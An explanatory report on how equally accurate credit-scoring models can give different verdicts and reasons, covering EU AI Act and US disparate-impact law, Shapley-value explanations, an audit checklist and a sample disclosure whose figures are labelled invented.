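Frohnapfel and colleagues' claim about what the AI Act requires is open to doubt. When they quote Annex IV and Article 13, they leave out the words "or groups of persons". Because of those words, a provider could argue that it complies by reporting accuracy for men and women, or for different age groups. In their summary, they say the Act requires information about individuals, but in their analysis they conclude only that performance assessments can include it. In their favour, the Act lists persons separately from groups, so "persons" should have a meaning of its own. Courts have not settled the question, because these provisions do not apply yet.

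A second difficulty is that a conflict ratio does not measure accuracy, since unanimous models can all be wrong. A single verdict is either right or wrong, so any *degree* of accuracy for one person has to come from the results of similar people. The lender already gets such a figure for each kind of split by checking its vote shares against past loans, and that figure would be useful on either reading of the Act.

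### Later dates and missing standards

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

The delay was partly due to the late arrival of the harmonised standards, technical standards that the EU commissions from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. They are voluntary, but a provider that follows them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. The European Commission acknowledges that the two bodies missed their August 2025 deadline. In July 2026, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) still described the standards as forthcoming.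 Frohnapfel and colleagues could not tell whether the standards would cover individual performance at all.

A lender should not wait for the harmonised standards, because the new dates are fixed and do not depend on when the standards appear, according to Legal 500. Annex IV requires a provider that has applied no harmonised standard to describe in detail what it did instead, and that description could include a test for conflicting verdicts. Small lenders may have less to write, since the Omnibus simplifies documentation for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* page.

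### The American argument for a duty to search

In the United States, the legal debate about equally good models has centred on discrimination. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a policy that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful even if the disadvantage is unintended. The claimant must first show the disparity, and the firm must then show that the policy serves a legitimate business need. The claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the same need with less disparity.

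Emily Black and colleagues argued in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that, because of predictive multiplicity, a firm defending its model should have to show that it made a reasonable search for a fairer model among equally accurate ones. The developer is best placed to search, because claimants rarely have the data or the training code. A lender can hardly call its model necessary if it never checked whether another training run would have produced a smaller gap between groups.

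Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas accept the aim but show why "less discriminatory" is hard to define. Someone who already knows which borrowers repaid can always construct a rule that fits those records perfectly, so with hindsight almost any model looks replaceable. A fair comparison needs data that neither model was fitted to, and their simulated searches showed that even then a small advantage may not last. They conclude that the law needs a standard of reasonableness and can't rely on a formula alone. An auditor should therefore judge the search by what the lender could have known at the time.

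The law on this duty is unsettled. Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act for employment in 1991, but in credit the doctrine has depended more on regulation, and federal policy has turned against it. In April 2025 the president ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the doctrine from its credit rules. States also have their own discrimination laws, so a US lender needs to confirm which federal and state rules are in force when it deploys a model. It has good reason to keep a record of its search either way.

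### Equally good models can give different reasons

US lenders must also tell refused applicants the main reasons. A common way to extract reasons from a complex model is the Shapley value, which divides a prediction among the facts that went into it. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's prediction when it has only the applicant's facts in the set *S* and takes the rest from a typical applicant. With *M* facts in all, the contribution of fact *k* is

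*φ*ₖ = (1/*M*) Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*k*}) − *v*(*S*)] / C(*M* − 1, |*S*|),

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other facts, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. In other words, it is the average change in the prediction when fact *k* joins the others.

Suppose two models use only income and the number of credit lines, and predict these risks of default:

| Facts taken from the applicant | Model A | Model B |
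|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 20% |
| Credit lines only | 26% | 17% |
| Income only | 34% | 54% |
| Both | 48% | 48% |

In model A, the applicant's credit lines raise her estimated risk by 6 points by themselves and 14 points once her income is included, an average of 10. In model B, they lower it by 3 and 6 points, an average of 4.5. Both models put her risk at 48 per cent, so the lender would refuse her with either. With model A, the lender would cite her credit lines as a reason for the refusal, even though model B counts them in her favour.

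Brunet, Anderson and Zemel measured how often this happens with real data in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (2022). They used two credit datasets and one of car-insurance claims. For each, they trained 100 models that differed only in the seed and compared the reasons those models gave for 1,000 people. Two models gave a different set of top three reasons in 35.6 to 72.1 per cent of comparisons, depending on the dataset and on how the researchers defined a typical applicant. Direct contradictions, where at least one of the top five reasons changed direction, were rarer, occurring in 0.6 to 20.1 per cent of comparisons. When the models also differed in type and settings, contradictions occurred in 19.5 to 62.7 per cent.

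Actual refusal notices might change less often than the first of these figures suggests, because a swap between a third and a fourth reason of almost equal weight counts as a difference. The top three reasons can also include facts in the applicant's favour, which a refusal notice would omit.

Models can agree on a verdict for different reasons. On two of the three datasets, how much the models' predictions for a person differed was almost unrelated to how well the models' reasons matched (rank correlations from −0.17 to 0.23). The lender therefore has to check the reasons for unanimous refusals too.

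A notice based on model A can describe that model accurately, but it is harder to defend as a statement of what is wrong with the application. The applicant might close two credit lines, reapply after the lender has retrained, and find that the change hurts her application under the new model.

Averaging the models reduces the problem. The Shapley formula only adds, subtracts and averages predictions, so the Shapley value for an average of several models is the average of their separate values. In the average of models A and B, credit lines add 2.75 points and income adds 25.25, which makes income the main reason. But a notice has to explain the decision the lender made. If a loan officer decided a contested case, the notice should give the officer's reasons.

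### The audit, in order

An auditor who receives only the finished model can test its accuracy, but can't tell whether it was the first run or the best of 200. The history of the model has to come first, because it determines how much the later figures are worth:

1. Request a list of every training run, including failed and discarded ones, with its date, seed, data version and the reason for discarding it. Compare the list with the records of computing time.
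2. Ask how the developer chose the deployed model, when it wrote down the rule, and on which data it applied it. If it chose by a score, ask for the result on fresh cases.
3. Find out which factors varied between runs: seeds, training records, settings, hardware and, for a language model, which stages of training. A low conflict figure covers only the factors that changed.
4. Obtain the vote count for every test case, with accuracy for each kind of split and conflict for each group of people.
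5. If a judge model graded anything, ask for its flip rate on identical reruns, the formula behind it, and the number of reruns.
6. Get the written rule for split cases, including who reviews them and what the reviewer sees first.
7. Draw a random sample of split cases from actual use and check that the lender followed the rule.

The auditor can partly test the answer to the second request. Suppose the developer trains 19 new runs with seeds the auditor picks, and the auditor scores them alongside the deployed model on the test the developer reported. If the developer didn't choose the deployed model for its score, it has a 1 in 20 chance of coming first, so first place is a reason to ask about undisclosed selection. A lower place proves little, because even a model the developer had secretly picked as the best of ten would come first only about 34 per cent of the time (10/29).

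An average score is not enough to meet the fifth request. When Yorke replaced one judge model with another, the overall score moved by 0.18 points out of 100, but 38.3 per cent of outcomes changed. Yorke recommends choosing a few reasonable sets of instructions in advance, running each twice, and reporting both the change in the overall score and the share of outcomes that changed. Each set needs its own repeat because the flip rate depends heavily on the instructions.

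The last request needs only a small sample. If the auditor checks 60 randomly chosen split cases and the lender followed the rule in all of them, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the lender broke the rule in fewer than about 5 per cent of all split cases.

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for performance tests with measures of uncertainty and for formal documentation of the results, but it does not specify a number of training runs or reruns. An auditor should therefore ask the developer to justify the number it chose by stating how much conflict between verdicts that many runs could have missed.

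### A one-page disclosure for the lender

Suppose the lender now lets its ten networks vote and requires nine matching votes for an automatic verdict. Its disclosure, with invented figures, might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Credit model, version 3. Ten neural networks predict whether an applicant will repay |
| Training runs | 12 started. Two discarded before testing, after a hardware fault stopped them |
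| Choice of model | All ten complete runs vote. Rule dated 3 March, before training began |
| Factors varied | Seed only (starting weights, data order, dropout) |
| Wider test | 50 networks, each on its own resampled loans. Cases with less than 90% agreement rose from 14% to 19% |
| Average accuracy | 82.0% for one network, on 2,000 loans not used in training |
| Conflict by case | 1,560 loans unanimous, 160 split nine to one, 280 more evenly split. Two networks disagree on 8% of loans on average |
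| Accuracy by split | Unanimous verdicts 88% correct, nine-to-one verdicts 78% |
| Referral by group | Women: 99 of 900 (11%). Men: 181 of 1,100 (16%) |
| Split cases | Fewer than nine matching votes: a loan officer records a provisional view before seeing the votes |
| Judge model | Chooses the clearer of two draft letters, never the loan verdict. 20 runs per pair. Repeating the whole procedure changed 9 of 200 outcomes |
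| Rule in use | April to June: 161 of 1,150 applications had fewer than nine matching votes. An officer decided 158. Three received the majority verdict by mistake and were reopened |
| Limits | Outcomes known only for approved applicants. No recession data. No other type of model tested |

If the lender had published only the average accuracy of 82 per cent, a deployer would not have known that 14 per cent of loans produced no automatic verdict, or that about one in eight unanimous verdicts was wrong. Recital 74 of the AI Act urges providers to avoid misleading statements when describing performance (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 74*).

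The 14 per cent referral rate has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points from the choice of test loans. That margin excludes variation from the choice of networks, and another ten runs might have split on more or fewer cases. The difference between men's and women's referral rates also needs an explanation, because men are more likely to have to wait for a loan officer.

From the page, the applicant mainly needs to know that seven of ten models predicted she would repay, that the lender requires nine, and that a loan officer therefore decided her case. If the officer refused her, she also needs the officer's reasons and a way to contest them.

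### A recorded seed makes a verdict reproducible, not justified

Repeating a training run with the same seed can't show whether a verdict depended on that seed. Suppose a lender says its process isn't arbitrary because it always uses seed 17 and anyone can repeat the training. The auditor repeats it on the same hardware and software and gets the same network, which again refuses the applicant. This is good evidence that the lender used the model it described and did not alter the verdict afterwards. But the auditor would get the same refusal even if every other seed led to an approval.

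Recording seeds is still worth the small effort, because without them the auditor could not rebuild the discarded runs or confirm the reported vote counts. If the lender also fixes its list of seeds before training, it can't keep trying seeds until it gets a verdict it likes. Justifying a particular refusal takes different evidence, such as agreement among comparable models, a good track record on similar cases, or facts in the file that a reviewer has checked.

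### Why an audit does not automatically cover the next model

When the lender retrains next year, a new seed alone would change about 160 of a single network's verdicts on the 2,000 test loans, based on the 8 per cent disagreement in the disclosure above. Voting would reduce that number, but new loan data would cause further changes. The reasons given to refused applicants and the gaps between groups could also change.

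EU law only partly covers this. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification" (text on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* page). The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes this as a change that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture. It separately treats systems that keep learning during use, provided the provider planned the changes in advance. Neither passage mentions routine retraining with a new seed. Annex IV requires a description of relevant changes over the system's lifetime, so the lender would probably have to record the new model even if the model needed no new assessment.

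The Omnibus leaves a larger gap. A system already in use before 2 December 2027 is subject to the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender could argue that retraining by the same method leaves the design unchanged. If that argument succeeded, the lender could replace its model every year without having to produce the documentation described above.

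An auditor can deal with this by approving a training procedure and setting limits on its results. The lender's description of its method and its rule for split cases can carry over to the next model, but the vote counts, group figures and reasons must be measured again on recent loans. The auditor might let the new version go live without a full audit if the referral rate stays between 12 and 16 per cent and the difference between men and women does not grow. If the rate rose to 20 per cent, the new version would need its own audit, even if the lender had changed only the seed and the latest year of loans.
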